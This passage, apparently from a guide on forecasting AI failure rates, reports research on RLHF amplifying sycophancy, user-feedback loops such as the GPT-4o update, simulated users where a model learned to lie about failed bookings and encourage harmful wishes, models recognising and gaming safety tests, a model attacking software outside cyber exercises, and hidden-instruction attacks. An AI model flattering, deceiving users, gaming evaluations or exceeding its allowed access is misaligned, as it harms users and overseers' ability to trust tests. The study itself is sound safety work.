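How much the increase compounds depends on which model the penalty measures distance from. If every round penalises distance from the original model, repeating the training leads back to the same optimum, and the rate in the example stays at 74 per 100,000. In practice, the reference can also move gradually. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes 15 successive versions of the model behind Meta's AI characters on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. Its penalty uses a moving average of the initial model and later checkpoints, so the reference lags behind the model being trained.

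A constant bonus is also a simplification. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) works out the general case for reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Its result implies that training multiplies the odds of a feature by exactly the average of e^(score/β) among answers with the feature, divided by the same average among answers without it. These averages give great weight to the highest scores. In an invented example, every honest answer scores 1, while flattering answers score 0 in 95% of cases and 5 in the rest. Flattery scores only 0.25 on average, and with a strong penalty (β = 10) training makes it slightly rarer. With a weak penalty (β = 1), the few flattering answers that score 5 dominate the average and the odds of flattery triple, although an audit that compared only average scores would have predicted a decrease.

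In tests by Shapira and colleagues, the average gap in reward between agreeing and correcting replies predicted whether selecting for higher reward would increase or reduce sycophancy. They took factual questions in which the user suggests a wrong answer, generated 64 replies that agreed and 64 that corrected the user, and scored them all with public reward models. The agreeing replies scored higher on average on roughly 30 to 40% of the questions. The team then had a model write several answers to each question and kept the highest-scoring one. Choosing from more answers produced more sycophancy on the questions where agreement scored higher, and less on the others. However, the team only selected among finished answers in these tests, and the mathematics assumes unlimited preference data and an exact optimum.

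The bonus may also change from round to round. Meta retrained its reward models as new preference data came in. Nie and colleagues found that a reward model trained on data up to September 2024 picked the preferred reply in later batches of live chats only 50 to 51% of the time, which is about chance. If a reward model's preferences carry over that poorly to new conversations, a bonus measured in one round is weak evidence about the bonus two rounds later.

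Even without an early stop, training may fail to amplify a rare behaviour, because it can only reward a behaviour that appears in the sampled answers. If the behaviour occurs in 1 in 10,000 relevant answers, a training run with 5,000 such answers has a 61% chance of containing no examples. The behaviour might still become more frequent as a side effect of rewarding something similar, as mentions of goblins apparently did outside the Nerdy personality.

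Overshooting happens when the reward model gives high scores to answers unlike those it was trained on. Version 12 of Meta's model is a well-documented case. On prompts from user traffic, the reward model scored its replies above the previous version's 70.7% of the time, compared with 50 to 65% for successful versions. On internal prompts the figure was only 43.7%. Emoji use had risen sharply, and in a test with real users, active users' engagement fell by 2.9%. The team concluded that training had led the model to produce replies that the reward model could not score reliably, and it now treats a rate above 65% as a warning.

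### When users supply the reward

One feedback loop starts when users react to a model's replies, for example with a thumbs-up or a heart. The developer trains a reward model to predict which replies will get that reaction, trains the chat model using those predictions as rewards, and releases it. Users then react to the new model's replies, and the process repeats. Developers have a commercial reason to train on recent conversations. Meta found that using prompts from conversations with the latest version, instead of from older conversations, improved its measure of engagement depth by 10.6%.

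In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) studied one cycle of such a loop with real users of the Meta AI chatbot. About 0.1% of the chatbot's messages received a "Love" reaction. The team trained a reward model on a million examples to predict these reactions, then trained three versions of the chatbot that differed only in the weight given to the prediction. Each version answered at least a million prompts from randomly assigned users.

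| Weight on predicted Love reactions | Change in Love reactions | Replies containing "bye", per 100,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | baseline | 720 |
| 0.1 | +9.7% | 2,000 |
| 0.3 | +28% | 2,800 |

People tend to leave a Love reaction at the end of a pleasant conversation, so messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as average to have one. The reward model learned this association, which taught the chatbot to say goodbye. The version trained with the higher weight on Love reactions sometimes said goodbye turn after turn when a user had typed something unclear. Both trained versions also asked about half as many follow-up questions. Helpfulness scores fell by 4% at the lower weight and 16% at the higher one. The higher-weight version still received the most Love reactions, so a developer who judged the three versions by those alone would have released the least helpful one.

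### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT over 24 and 25 April 2025. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week. The updated model flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. In its first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback". It published a more detailed explanation, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, on 2 May.

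The update combined several changes, including better use of user feedback, memory and fresher data. Each had looked beneficial when OpenAI tested it alone. One change added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI's early assessment was that the changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the primary reward lowers the score of a flattering answer by 0.3 and a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings raises it by 0.2. The total is −0.1, so training makes flattery rarer. If another change halves the influence of the primary reward, the total becomes +0.05, and the same training makes flattery more common. Adding the thumbs reward or weakening the primary reward alone would have left the total negative, so an audit should score answers with the full combination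 of rewards.

OpenAI's offline evaluations, which score a model's answers to prepared prompts, generally looked good, though none of those required for launch tracked sycophancy. The company also ran an A/B test, which gave the new model to a small share of users, and they seemed to like it. But OpenAI used thumbs ratings both as part of the new reward and as one of the measures in its A/B tests. A model that had learned to win approval by flattering people would do well on both, so the A/B test gave little independent evidence about flattery.

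The best warning came from OpenAI's expert testers. Some said the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, and some worried about its tone and style, although the hands-on testing did not explicitly flag sycophancy. OpenAI had to decide whether a few subjective impressions should outweigh good results from evaluations and an A/B test. It launched the model because of the positive signals from users, and later called this the wrong decision.

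OpenAI watched early usage for two days, and by Sunday it was clear that the model was not behaving as intended. Late that night the company changed the system prompt, the instructions the model receives before a conversation, to limit the damage. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. It then promised to add sycophancy tests to its launch process and to treat behavioural problems as grounds for blocking a launch, even when the A/B results look good.

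This episode suggests that training on user feedback can make sycophancy more frequent, but a forecaster can't estimate a growth rate from it. OpenAI didn't report how often the model gave sycophantic replies before or after the update, and didn't describe a comparison model trained without the thumbs signal. It was also cautious about the cause, saying that the changes "may have played a part" and that user feedback "likely" amplified the shift.

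### Simulated users and the susceptible few

Five months before the GPT-4o update, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) produced a far more extreme version of the problem in a simulation, described in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*. They started from Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model Meta had already trained to behave safely, and had other language models play the users and rate its replies. In each round, they trained the model towards highly rated conversations and away from poorly rated ones, then collected new conversations with the updated model.

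Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds. In one setting, the model tried to book a ticket and the booking tool returned an error that the user could not see. Users gave poor ratings when the model reported the error, so it learned to claim that the booking had succeeded. In another setting, the model learned to agree with any political opinion, however extreme.

The finding that matters most for estimating frequency comes from simulated therapy conversations in which some users approved when the model encouraged a harmful wish, such as a return to drugs, and the rest did not. Even when only 2% of users were susceptible, the model learned to recognise them from the conversation and encourage their harmful wishes, while giving everybody else appropriate advice. The descriptions of susceptible users included hints that they were gullible or dependent, but the researchers report that the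 result held without these hints.

The odds formula explains how a small minority can have such an effect. It applies to each prompt separately, so if a model can tell two groups of users apart, its failure rate can rise for one and fall for the other. Suppose the failure rate starts at 10 per 100,000 replies for everyone, and u/β is +2 for a susceptible 2% of traffic and −2 for the other 98%. After three rounds, the rate is 3,878 per 100,000 for the susceptible group and close to zero for the others. The overall rate has risen from 10 to about 78 per 100,000, even though the average bonus across all users was negative.

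Williams and colleagues tried two safeguards. Mixing ordinary safety examples into every training round reduced the harm only a little, even when they made up as much as 75% of the data. They also had a stronger model, GPT-4o-mini, remove harmful conversations before training. This often helped, but in the booking task the trained model stopped lying about success and began talking users out of booking instead. Public tests for sycophancy and toxicity often showed no change after the harmful training, and they showed no difference between the original model and the one trained with 2% susceptible users.

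These experiments had no real users, and the researchers deliberately chose settings where bad behaviour might earn approval. They describe the feedback as plausible for certain minorities of users and call one of the settings unrealistic. The results are therefore weak evidence of how often such behaviour would occur in a commercial product.

Later evidence from real conversations supports part of the premise, that some users approve of replies that may harm them. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) analysed 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's Claude, looking for replies that could distort a user's beliefs, make moral judgements on the user's behalf, or take over personal decisions. The most common severe form, a potential to distort beliefs about reality, occurred in fewer than 1 in 1,000 conversations. In a separate set of conversations that users had rated,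 those with moderate or severe potential for any of these effects received thumbs-up ratings more often than the baseline. The researchers did not train a model on these ratings, and they add that the ratings could also reflect a robust wish to defer to someone else.

### Failures that user feedback reduces

Feedback from users also removes failures, so a forecast that leaves this out would be too pessimistic. OpenAI points out that a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong. Over 15 versions of Meta's model, refusals of harmless requests fell from over 20% to under 5% on prompts from user traffic. The model had also been answering Hindi speakers in English. After the team trained against examples collected from real traffic, this failure fell from 75% to 1.5% on a deliberately hard set of prompts. Endlessly repeating replies became 57.8% less frequent in real use.

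Not all of this improvement came from rewarding approval. Meta took its main reward from trained annotators and used much of the user data to show them where the model went wrong. Nie and colleagues predicted thumbs-up ratings and whether people would keep chatting, but used these predictions only to select training examples. They call the effective use of such signals in reinforcement learning an open question.

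For each suspected failure, the developer can ask whether a user would notice it and dislike it at the time. A needless refusal or a reply in the wrong language annoys people, so training on their reactions should make it rarer. But users enjoy flattery, and they can't detect a false claim to have run a search without seeing the system log. Training on their approval will probably make both failures more common unless another reward discourages them.

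### Measuring the loop before release

Developers can check whether user approval favours a failure by comparing it with an independent judgement. They take replies to similar requests, some with the failure and some without, and calculate the share of each that users approved. Independent graders who can see the facts, such as the search log, then rate the same replies. If users give a thumbs-up to 3% of false search claims and 1% of honest admissions, but the graders prefer the admissions, then the approval signal favours the failure. Where no independent rating exists, users' later regret can be used instead. Sharma and colleagues found users who had sent personal messages written by the model and afterwards felt that "it wasn't me".

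Regret takes time to appear, so researchers have looked for ways to obtain it sooner. *RLHS* (2025) proposes showing evaluators a simulated outcome of the user's decision before they rate the advice. In *Optimizing Sparse Outcomes Through Dense Behavioral Signals via Value-Guided Preference Distillation* (2026), the reward model predicts several user behaviours over different periods instead of a single reaction. This could show a developer that a type of reply gets hearts today but leads to fewer visits next month. Users who have become dependent on the model also come back, so return visits don't prove quality.

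The developer should also calculate the bonus separately for each group of users, since an average can hide a small group with a large positive bonus. The useful groupings are those the model can detect from a conversation, such as the topic, the user's apparent mood, or signs of dependence. Han and colleagues split their results by use and found the largest increases in Love reactions in role-play, relationship support and companionship. An audit of flattery should probably start with those conversations.

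If the audit finds an unwanted bonus, the developer can subtract it. Shapira and colleagues prove that a penalty on agreement with false beliefs is the smallest correction that stops training from increasing sycophancy. If the bonus is constant, the right penalty equals the bonus. They did not train a model this way. The penalty also needs a detector that can distinguish agreement from politeness, even while training rewards answers the detector misses.

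Counts from successive checkpoints can show how fast the failure is growing. Suppose three checkpoints, separated by equal amounts of training, fail 20, 60 and 170 times per 100,000 answers. The odds of failure grew by a factor of 3.0 and then 2.8. If they grow at about the same pace over another equal stretch of training, the rate would reach roughly 490 per 100,000, while no further growth would leave it at 170. The first count is imprecise, because a second sample of 100,000 answers from the same checkpoint could easily contain 15 failures or 25. Prompts that invite the failure give larger counts from the same number of answers.

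A forecast that assumes a constant growth factor can be far off. In Meta's experiment, raising the weight on Love reactions from 0 to 0.1 multiplied the odds of a "bye" by 2.8. If the bonus were proportional to the weight, a weight of 0.3 would multiply the odds by about 22 (2.8 cubed), putting "bye" in about 14% of replies. The actual figure at 0.3 was 2.8%. The team trained for each goal on a separate set of prompts, so the bonus may not have tripled with the weight, but a forecaster would not have known how much to adjust for this. Developers also intervene. Needless refusals on Meta's internal prompts rose above 30% in versions 5 and 6 and settled at around 20% by version 15, after the team had responded to them.

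The retraining schedule determines whether the forecast should include any of this growth. If the weights stay fixed for the 28 days after release, users' approval cannot make the failure more frequent through retraining, although a user and the model can still reinforce each other within a conversation. If the developer plans to release a retrained version on day 14, the forecast needs a separate failure rate for each version.

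## What standard safety tests say about frequency

Once a version is nearly ready for release, the developer can test it directly. In a standard safety test, the model responds to a fixed set of prompts, a grader labels the replies, and the developer reports the percentage that break its rules. For most of the OpenAI tests discussed below, this percentage is between 60 and 1,200 times the rate in real use, and a model with a better score can still fail more often after release than one with a worse score.

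### How the choice of prompts distorts the score

OpenAI calls its main tests of disallowed content Challenging Prompts. According to its *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026), the safety report for that model, the company chose real cases that its existing models handled badly, as it did for its test of hard mental-health conversations. It switched to harder prompts because recent models were scoring close to perfectly on its older test set, which had stopped showing small changes in safety, as OpenAI noted when it released GPT-5. Hard prompts show differences between models, but they make up a tiny and unknown share of traffic.

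Suppose 1 in 5,000 prompts is hard, and the model fails on 10% of hard prompts and 1 in 100,000 ordinary ones. Out of 100,000 replies, 20 are to hard prompts, and two of those fail. About one of the rest fails, so the overall failure rate is about 3 per 100,000. A test of only hard prompts gives a failure rate of 10%, or 10,000 per 100,000.

Now suppose a new model fails on 5% of hard prompts and on 2 in 100,000 ordinary ones. Hard prompts produce one failure per 100,000 replies, and ordinary prompts produce two. The test score has halved, but the failure rate in real use is still about 3 per 100,000.

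Dividing every score by the same number won't fix this, because the right divisor can differ between models. In the invented example, it is about 3,300 for the old model and 1,700 for the new one. OpenAI uses a single divisor in a test of whether ChatGPT's replies show harmful gender stereotypes when a user gives a typically male or female name. It chose more than 600 prompts to be about ten times as difficult as normal traffic, and divides the result by 10 to estimate the bias in ordinary use. That works only if the test is ten times as hard for every model.

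Choosing prompts because an earlier model failed on them also favours the newer model. Suppose two models each fail on 100 prompts out of a million, and 40 of those prompts are the same. If the developer builds a test from the old model's failures, the old model fails all of it and the new one fails 40%, although their real failure rates are identical. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) acknowledges this effect in tests of jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's refusals. Astra refused more often than the older GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI says the older models' lower scores were to be expected, because the attackers had designed the prompts to defeat earlier models.

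A single unusual type of request can also change the score. In OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026), the failure rate on the hate prompts rose from 5.7% for GPT-5.4 to 13.2% for GPT-5.5. OpenAI traced the result to requests to translate text containing disallowed content. Its policies allow such translations.

### Challenging Prompts as forecasts

In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues checked OpenAI's test scores against what happened after release. For each of nine categories of disallowed content, they asked whether the test score and the real rate moved in the same direction at each of three successive upgrades, from GPT-5 to GPT-5.1, then to GPT-5.2, then to GPT-5.4. This gave 27 comparisons. They measured the real rates by having a grader label replies from about 200,000 ChatGPT conversations with each of the first three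 models and 700,000 with GPT-5.4.

The tests correctly predicted whether the real rate would rise or fall in 16 of the 27 comparisons. Small changes are hard to predict and matter less, so it is fairer to judge the tests on the 13 cases where the real rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5. The tests got 7 of those right, and random guessing would do at least as well half the time. Three of the six misses were for extremism, where the real rate changed by factors of 2.5 to 18. No model failed any of the extremism prompts, so the scores could not show a direction. Without those three cases, the tests were right in 7 out of 10, which is better than guessing but could easily be luck.

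The test results were most misleading for violent wrongdoing, which means helping with requests about violent harm or related crimes. From GPT-5 to GPT-5.1, the test failure rate rose from 1.8% to 4.1%, while the rate in production traffic fell from 35.2 to 19.7 per 100,000 replies. At the next upgrade, to GPT-5.2, the test failure rate fell while the production rate rose, and the reverse happened for GPT-5.4.

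One possible reason is that the test scores tended to move together. GPT-5.1 did worse than GPT-5 in all eight categories where the score changed, and GPT-5.2 did better than GPT-5.1 in all eight. But the real rates rose in some categories and fell in others. Perhaps the hard prompts mainly measure how strict a model is with borderline requests in general, while the real rate in each category also depends on how the model handles easier requests, which are far more common.

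To get an actual rate from a test score, Williams and colleagues fitted a line to the logarithms of the past figures:

ln(production rate) = α × ln(test failure rate) + β

Equivalently, the production rate is e^β × (test failure rate)^α. If α is 1, the two rates are proportional, as OpenAI assumes when it divides its bias score by 10. If α is 0, the production rate does not depend on the test score. The researchers estimated α and β separately for each category from GPT-5, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, then used GPT-5.4's test score to predict its production rate.

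| Category | GPT-5.4's test failures | Rate predicted from the test, per 100,000 | Actual rate, per 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harassment | 21.0% | 47.6 | 63.4 |
| Violence (graphic depictions) | 16.9% | 12.1 | 13.7 |
| Sexual content | 6.7% | 53.9 | 110.2 |
| Hate | 5.7% | 18.6 | 39.0 |
| Sexual content involving minors | 3.4% | 6.6 | 12.3 |
| Violent wrongdoing | 2.9% | 23.7 | 15.9 |
| Self-harm | 1.3% | 4.5 | 3.7 |
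| Non-violent wrongdoing | 0.0% | 0.7 | 11.4 |
| Extremism | 0.0% | 0.1 | 4.6 |

The raw scores are a poor guide even to which failures are most common. In the test, GPT-5.4 failed on graphic violence two and a half times as often as on sexual content, but in real use it produced disallowed sexual content eight times as often as graphic violence.

The fitted predictions look much better, with seven of the nine within a factor of about two. But the fitted line passes through the middle of the three past production rates, so ignoring the test and assuming that rates would stay near their past average would also have come close in several categories. Williams and colleagues also corrected an error in these estimates after seeing the real rates, and the correction made the tests look better. Replaying real conversations with the new model came closer to the real rates than the fitted predictions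 did in six of the nine categories.

Three past models are too few for such a fit. Any two points determine a line, so only the third provides a check on whether a line is appropriate. For violent wrongdoing, the published figures give an α of about −0.6, which means that doubling the test failures would lower the predicted real rate by a third. This is implausible as a general rule, and adding a fourth model could easily reverse it.

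The fit also can't use a score of zero, because zero has no logarithm. Williams and colleagues dealt with this by adding half a failure to each count. GPT-5.4 failed none of the non-violent wrongdoing prompts, so its adjusted score was far below the earlier models' scores, and extending the line that far gave a prediction 16 times too low. For extremism, all three past scores were zero, so any difference between the adjusted scores came from the number of prompts in each test, not from the models' behaviour.

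Even the past scores may change. Williams and colleagues used a failure rate of 16.3% for GPT-5.1 on non-violent wrongdoing, but the GPT-5.5 card, published in April 2026, gives GPT-5.1 a rate of 1.0% in what appears to be the same category. OpenAI tests the latest versions of its older models for each new card, which might explain some of the difference. A developer fitting such a line should rerun every past model on the same prompts with the same grader.

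### Models that recognise a test

Test results can also mislead if the model behaves differently when it recognises a test. This recognition, whether or not the model states it, is called evaluation awareness. Williams and colleagues measured it in GPT-5.2 in three ways. Like other reasoning models, GPT-5.2 writes out a chain of thought before it answers, and a second model can check this text for signs of awareness.

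A separate copy of GPT-5.2 measured detection by classifying the full transcript as real traffic or a test. A monitor measured stated awareness by looking for explicit statements in the chain of thought that this is a test of alignment, meaning whether the model behaves as its developers intend. A third measure was metagaming, which is reasoning about how the model's behaviour will be graded, rewarded or monitored. A model can do this without deciding whether it is in a test.

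| Source of the conversations | Identified as a test when asked | Stated awareness | Reasoning about oversight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real traffic | 5.38% | 0.018% | 0.12% |
| Simulated traffic | 5.12% | 0.007% | 0.076% |
| Tests for scheming (covertly working against the developer or user) | 99.99% | 26.80% | 61.87% |
| Tests for reward hacking | 100% | 1.20% | 76.03% |
| Four tests of capability | 98.9–100% | 0% | 0.84–29.06% |

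The simulated traffic consists of real past conversations in which GPT-5.2 wrote a new final reply. In this traffic, the rates of detection and of reasoning about oversight were much closer to those in real use than the rates in any of the tests were. The rate of stated awareness was also far closer to that in real use than the rates in the scheming and reward-hacking tests were. The capability tests showed no stated awareness, which the researchers had expected because the monitor flagged only mentions of alignment tests.

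The detection figures are less alarming than they look. GPT-5.2 identified tests largely by obvious features of their format, such as an exam-style question or a request to produce a file called solution.py. The real conversations it mistook for tests mostly involved people who were trying out the model or asking for help with schoolwork. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) points out that asking a model afterwards whether a conversation was a test does not establish that it noticed while answering.

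The 26.80% rate of stated awareness in the scheming tests comes almost entirely from one test. That test, about sabotaging safety research, supplied about 6,000 of the 10,000 samples and had a rate of 43.68%. In eight of the other 14 scheming tests, the monitor found no stated awareness. A developer should therefore measure awareness separately for each test.

A model may also recognise a test without mentioning it. Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, looked for a direction in the activations of six open models that separates tests from real use. They calculated it the same way as a persona vector, from prompts such as "You are talking to a real user" and "You are talking to an AI evaluator". At each model's best layer, a random real-use prompt scored closer to real use along this direction than a random test prompt more than 70% of the time,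 compared with 50% for guessing.

Yet at least 93.9% of each model's replies to test prompts contained no sign that the model knew it was being tested, and a prompt's position along the direction barely predicted whether the model would mention a test. The test prompts and the real ones came from different collections, so the direction may partly reflect their style. Still, a chain of thought that doesn't mention a test is weak evidence that the model hasn't noticed one.

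### Does recognising a test change behaviour?

A model that recognises a safety test might behave better than usual, so the test would understate the failure rate. It might instead behave more recklessly because it believes nothing in the scenario is real, so the test would overstate the rate. Researchers have found effects in both directions.

Williams and colleagues had monitors score, from 0 to 100, how much reasoning about oversight had affected GPT-5.2's decisions. The average was 72.7 in the reward-hacking tests, 50.5 in the scheming tests and 0.08 in real traffic. These scores suggest that the reasoning affects decisions in tests, but they come from a model's reading of the chain of thought rather than from an experiment, and they don't show whether the reasoning made bad behavior more or less likely.

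Researchers can alter a model's awareness of being tested by shifting its activations towards "test" or "real use" while it answers. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* cites work by Abdelnabi and Salem (2025) in which this changed safety-related behaviour by different amounts, and in different directions, depending on the model. OpenAI's *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (2026) reports that such shifts made the company's o3 model behave better in some tests and worse in others, and that sometimes a shift in either direction removed the bad behaviour.

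OpenAI also tracked o3 during its capabilities training, before any safety training. Stated awareness in alignment tests rose from 2% to 20.6%. In a test where the model could give a safety board a false copy of its survey answers, it reasoned about oversight increasingly often as training continued, but its rate of misaligned actions was close to the same at the end as at the start.

Part of the explanation may be that models misjudge what a test rewards. OpenAI describes how a model could correctly recognise an alignment test but wrongly conclude that it should obey a dangerous instruction. *Not All Eval-Awareness Is Equal* (2026) distinguishes between a model believing that its capabilities are being tested and believing that its safety is being tested, and associates the first belief with compliance. That analysis used 55 prompts that were especially likely to make the model suspect a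 test. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026) finds that, in open models, detecting a test is only weakly related to behaving differently in it.

The problem has become more pressing with newer models. Apollo Research, an outside evaluator, found that GPT-6 Astra stated awareness of being tested in 41.1% of samples at a high reasoning setting and 50.6% at the maximum, compared with 27.7% for GPT-5.5 at the high setting. Apollo concluded that Astra's low rates of misbehaviour in its tests were not substantial evidence for or against the model's alignment. The true rate of awareness may be higher, because Transformer noted that Astra puts less of its reasoning into words than earlier models did.

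The UK AI Security Institute had the opposite difficulty, because Astra behaved badly in its test. In 60 of 499 simulated cybersecurity exercises, Astra tried to attack open-source software outside the exercise. When the instructions ruled out internet access more explicitly, it did so in 2 of 500. Astra often considered that the environment might be simulated, and if it attacks only when it correctly believes this, the test overstates the danger. But the institute adds that in past security incidents, other companies' models had also said their environment might be simulated when parts of it were real.

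Models now sometimes show evaluation awareness in simulated traffic too. OpenAI replayed 54,218 tasks that its employees had given to Codex, and found evaluation awareness in 9.6% of Astra's attempts and 2.8% of GPT-5.6 Sol's. The rate in the original traffic, which came from several models, was 0.76%. Astra received 53% fewer flags for serious misbehaviour than Sol across all the tasks, and about 57% fewer after OpenAI removed every task in which either model had shown awareness. This makes it less likely that stated awareness explains Astra's better result, though the check can't remove cases where a model recognised the test but didn't say so.

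Other developers can split their results the same way. A large difference between the aware and unaware replies would be a reason to widen the forecast, but not to apply a fixed correction, because the aware replies may come from different kinds of prompts.

### Failures that still need a hard test

Hard tests are still needed, because a developer may need to know whether a severe failure can happen at all, whatever its rate. OpenAI tests Astra on conversations about self-harm and violence in which no single message reveals the danger, and on long exchanges with simulated users who push for a harmful reply. If the model encourages suicide in one of these tests, the developer has good reason to fix the problem before estimating how many such conversations will occur.

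Testing for failures that people provoke deliberately requires hard tests, because attackers choose their prompts and try again when they fail. The average failure rate over past traffic can be very low even if a persistent attacker nearly always succeeds. Gray Swan, a company that tests AI systems against attacks, therefore estimated how often at least one of 15 attempts would succeed. Its attacks hid instructions in material the model reads during a task, such as a web page. The estimated success rate was 27.0% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 8.5% for Astra with its safeguards on. To estimate how often attacks will succeed in real use, the developer would also have to forecast how many people will attack the model and how hard they will try.

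A test that covers one well-defined situation can contribute to a forecast if the developer knows how often that situation arises in real use. OpenAI gives its models tasks that would normally require a search, disables the search tool, and counts the replies in which the model doesn't admit that the tool isn't working. If a model failed to admit this 4% of the time, and the tool was broken for 1 in every 2,000 replies in real use, the failure would occur in 2 of every 100,000 replies overall. This estimate assumes that the test tasks resemble what users ask for when the tool breaks, which the developer can check against past conversations.

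Rare failures are the hardest to find in ordinary traffic. If a catastrophic failure occurs once in 10 million conversations, a replay of one million has about a 10% chance of containing one. Williams and colleagues add that old conversations may not trigger failures that depend on a new ability. If a release lets the model send email for the first time, no past conversation shows what users will ask it to send, so the developer has to write those prompts.

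## Replaying real conversations with the new model

A developer with an existing chat product already has millions of prompts from real users, so it doesn't have to invent typical ones. In deployment simulation, the developer takes real past conversations, removes the old model's reply to one of the user's messages, and has the unreleased model write that reply instead. The forecast failure rate is the share of new replies that contain a failure. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) briefly describes the method, and Williams and colleagues give the full results, including how the forecasts compared with failure rates after release.

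### From a past conversation to a predicted rate

The developer first samples user messages at random from recent production traffic, keeping the conversation before each message and deleting everything after it. Suppose a user asked for a train timetable, then for a cheaper route, then whether the model had checked the fares. If the developer samples the second message, the new model is given the timetable request, the old model's answer and the request for a cheaper route, and it writes the next reply.

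Every message should have the same chance of being selected, so that the result is a rate per reply. Drawing one message from each conversation would give a conversation with one message the same weight as a conversation with 100. The software that runs the new model should also match the live product as closely as possible.

An automated audit then searches the new replies for kinds of failure that nobody has listed yet. If it finds one, the developer adds it to the list, writes instructions for a grader, and freezes the instructions for every failure on the list. The grader labels the replies, and the developer records a predicted rate for each failure before deciding on the release. Williams and colleagues calculate it as

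predicted rate = (flagged replies + ½) ÷ (all replies + 1)

Adding half to the count of flagged replies avoids predicting that a failure will never happen just because none was flagged. If none of 200,000 replies is flagged, the predicted rate is 0.25 per 100,000.

After release, the developer runs the same frozen graders on the new model's real replies. This second measurement can reveal a kind of failure that the audit missed. It also shows whether each rate moved in the predicted direction and how close the predicted rates were to the measured ones.

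### The test on four versions of GPT-5

Williams and colleagues used about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from August 2025 to March 2026. They studied only the "Thinking" versions of GPT-5, GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, which are reasoning models. For GPT-5.4, they measured the real rates from 12 to 26 March, starting a week after release.

All the conversations came from users who let OpenAI use their data to improve its models. The team left out Temporary Chats, employees' conversations, ChatGPT Enterprise, Codex, and traffic from companies that build on OpenAI's API. It also left out conversations with file attachments, which its software couldn't process, so a developer can learn little from the results about how often the model misreads an uploaded contract. People who don't share their data may also write about different things from those who do.

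The team tracked 20 categories. Eleven cover harmful content, such as hate and emotional reliance (encouraging a harmful dependence on the model). Eight cover misleading or evasive behaviours, such as inventing a tool's output, and the last covers stated evaluation awareness. GPT-5 Thinking graded every reply, and it also read the chain of thought for the nine categories that don't concern harmful content.

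### Predicting the direction of change

The earlier check of OpenAI's Challenging Prompts used 27 comparisons in nine of these categories. In 13 of them, the real rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5. The simulation predicted the direction of 12 of these changes correctly, and Challenging Prompts predicted 7. Random guessing would get 12 or more right about once in 600 attempts. The simulation was wrong about sexual content in GPT-5.2, where it predicted a fall but the real rate rose from 53.0 to 88.7 per 100,000 replies.

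The advantage disappears for smaller changes. In the other 14 comparisons, the simulation was right 8 times and Challenging Prompts 9 times. Developers cannot know before release which rates will change a lot, which limits how much they can rely on the figure of 12 out of 13. They do know which changes the simulation predicts to be large, so its accuracy on those is more useful to them. By the published figures, it predicted a change by a factor of at least 1.5 in 12 of the 27 comparisons, and it was still right about the direction in 10 of those.

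### Predicting the rate itself

Across three releases and 20 categories, the predicted and real rates correlated at 0.91 on a logarithmic scale. The median error was a factor of 1.5, so if a failure occurs 10 times per 100,000 replies, a typical forecast would be 15 or 6.7.

A high correlation is easy to get here because some failures are a hundred times as common as others in every version of GPT-5. Any forecast that gets this broad order right will correlate well with the real rates. For GPT-5.4 alone, the published figures give a correlation of about 0.88 for the simulation and about 0.87 for a forecast that reuses GPT-5.2's old rates unchanged. The median error is about 1.5 for both.

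The two forecasts differ much more within single categories. The table gives five of the 20, in failures per 100,000 replies.

| Category | Simulation's forecast for GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.2's real rate | GPT-5.4's real rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 198.2 | 65.0 | 206.8 |
| Emotional reliance | 10.6 | 12.6 | 32.1 |
| Calculator hacking | 1.7 | 11.0 | 35.2 |
| Fabricated facts | 127.2 | 267.7 | 322.3 |
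| Claiming to have finished work that it had not | 281.2 | 256.0 | 259.1 |

The first row is the strongest evidence for the method. Lying about tools became three times as common, and the simulation predicted the new rate to within 5%. A forecast of no change would have been only a third of the actual rate. For emotional reliance, though, both forecasts missed a large increase, and the simulation predicted a small decrease.

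To compare the two forecasts over all 20 categories, the team used a score based on how improbable each forecast makes the observed count:

score = −[K × ln p + (N − K) × ln(1 − p)] ÷ N

Here p is the predicted rate, N is the number of real replies and K is the number the grader flagged. A lower score is better. The simulation scored better than the old rates in 11 of the 20 categories, but slightly worse on average.

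A sign-flip test measures how easily chance could produce such an average. If neither forecast were better, each category's difference in score would be equally likely to be positive or negative. The team therefore calculated the average for every combination of signs, about a million in all. About 66% of these averages favoured the simulation at least as much as the real result did (p = 0.66), so the study does not support the claim that simulation predicts better than assuming the new model will have the previous model's rates.

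That average depends on very few categories, because the score gives most weight to common failures. The simulation gained most on lying about tools and lost about as much on fabricated facts. It comes out ahead of the old rates if we leave out fabricated facts, and falls much further behind them if we leave out lying about tools instead. A threefold error on extremism, which has fewer than five cases per 100,000, hardly affects the result.

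The old rates were also hard to beat as a forecast for GPT-5.4, because many of its rates were close to GPT-5.2's. The simulation's forecast was closer than the old rate in 8 of the 11 categories that changed by a factor of at least 1.5, and in 3 of the 9 that changed less. A reasonable forecaster would use both, starting from the old rate and moving away from it where the simulation shows a clear change.

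### When OpenAI fixed its forecasts

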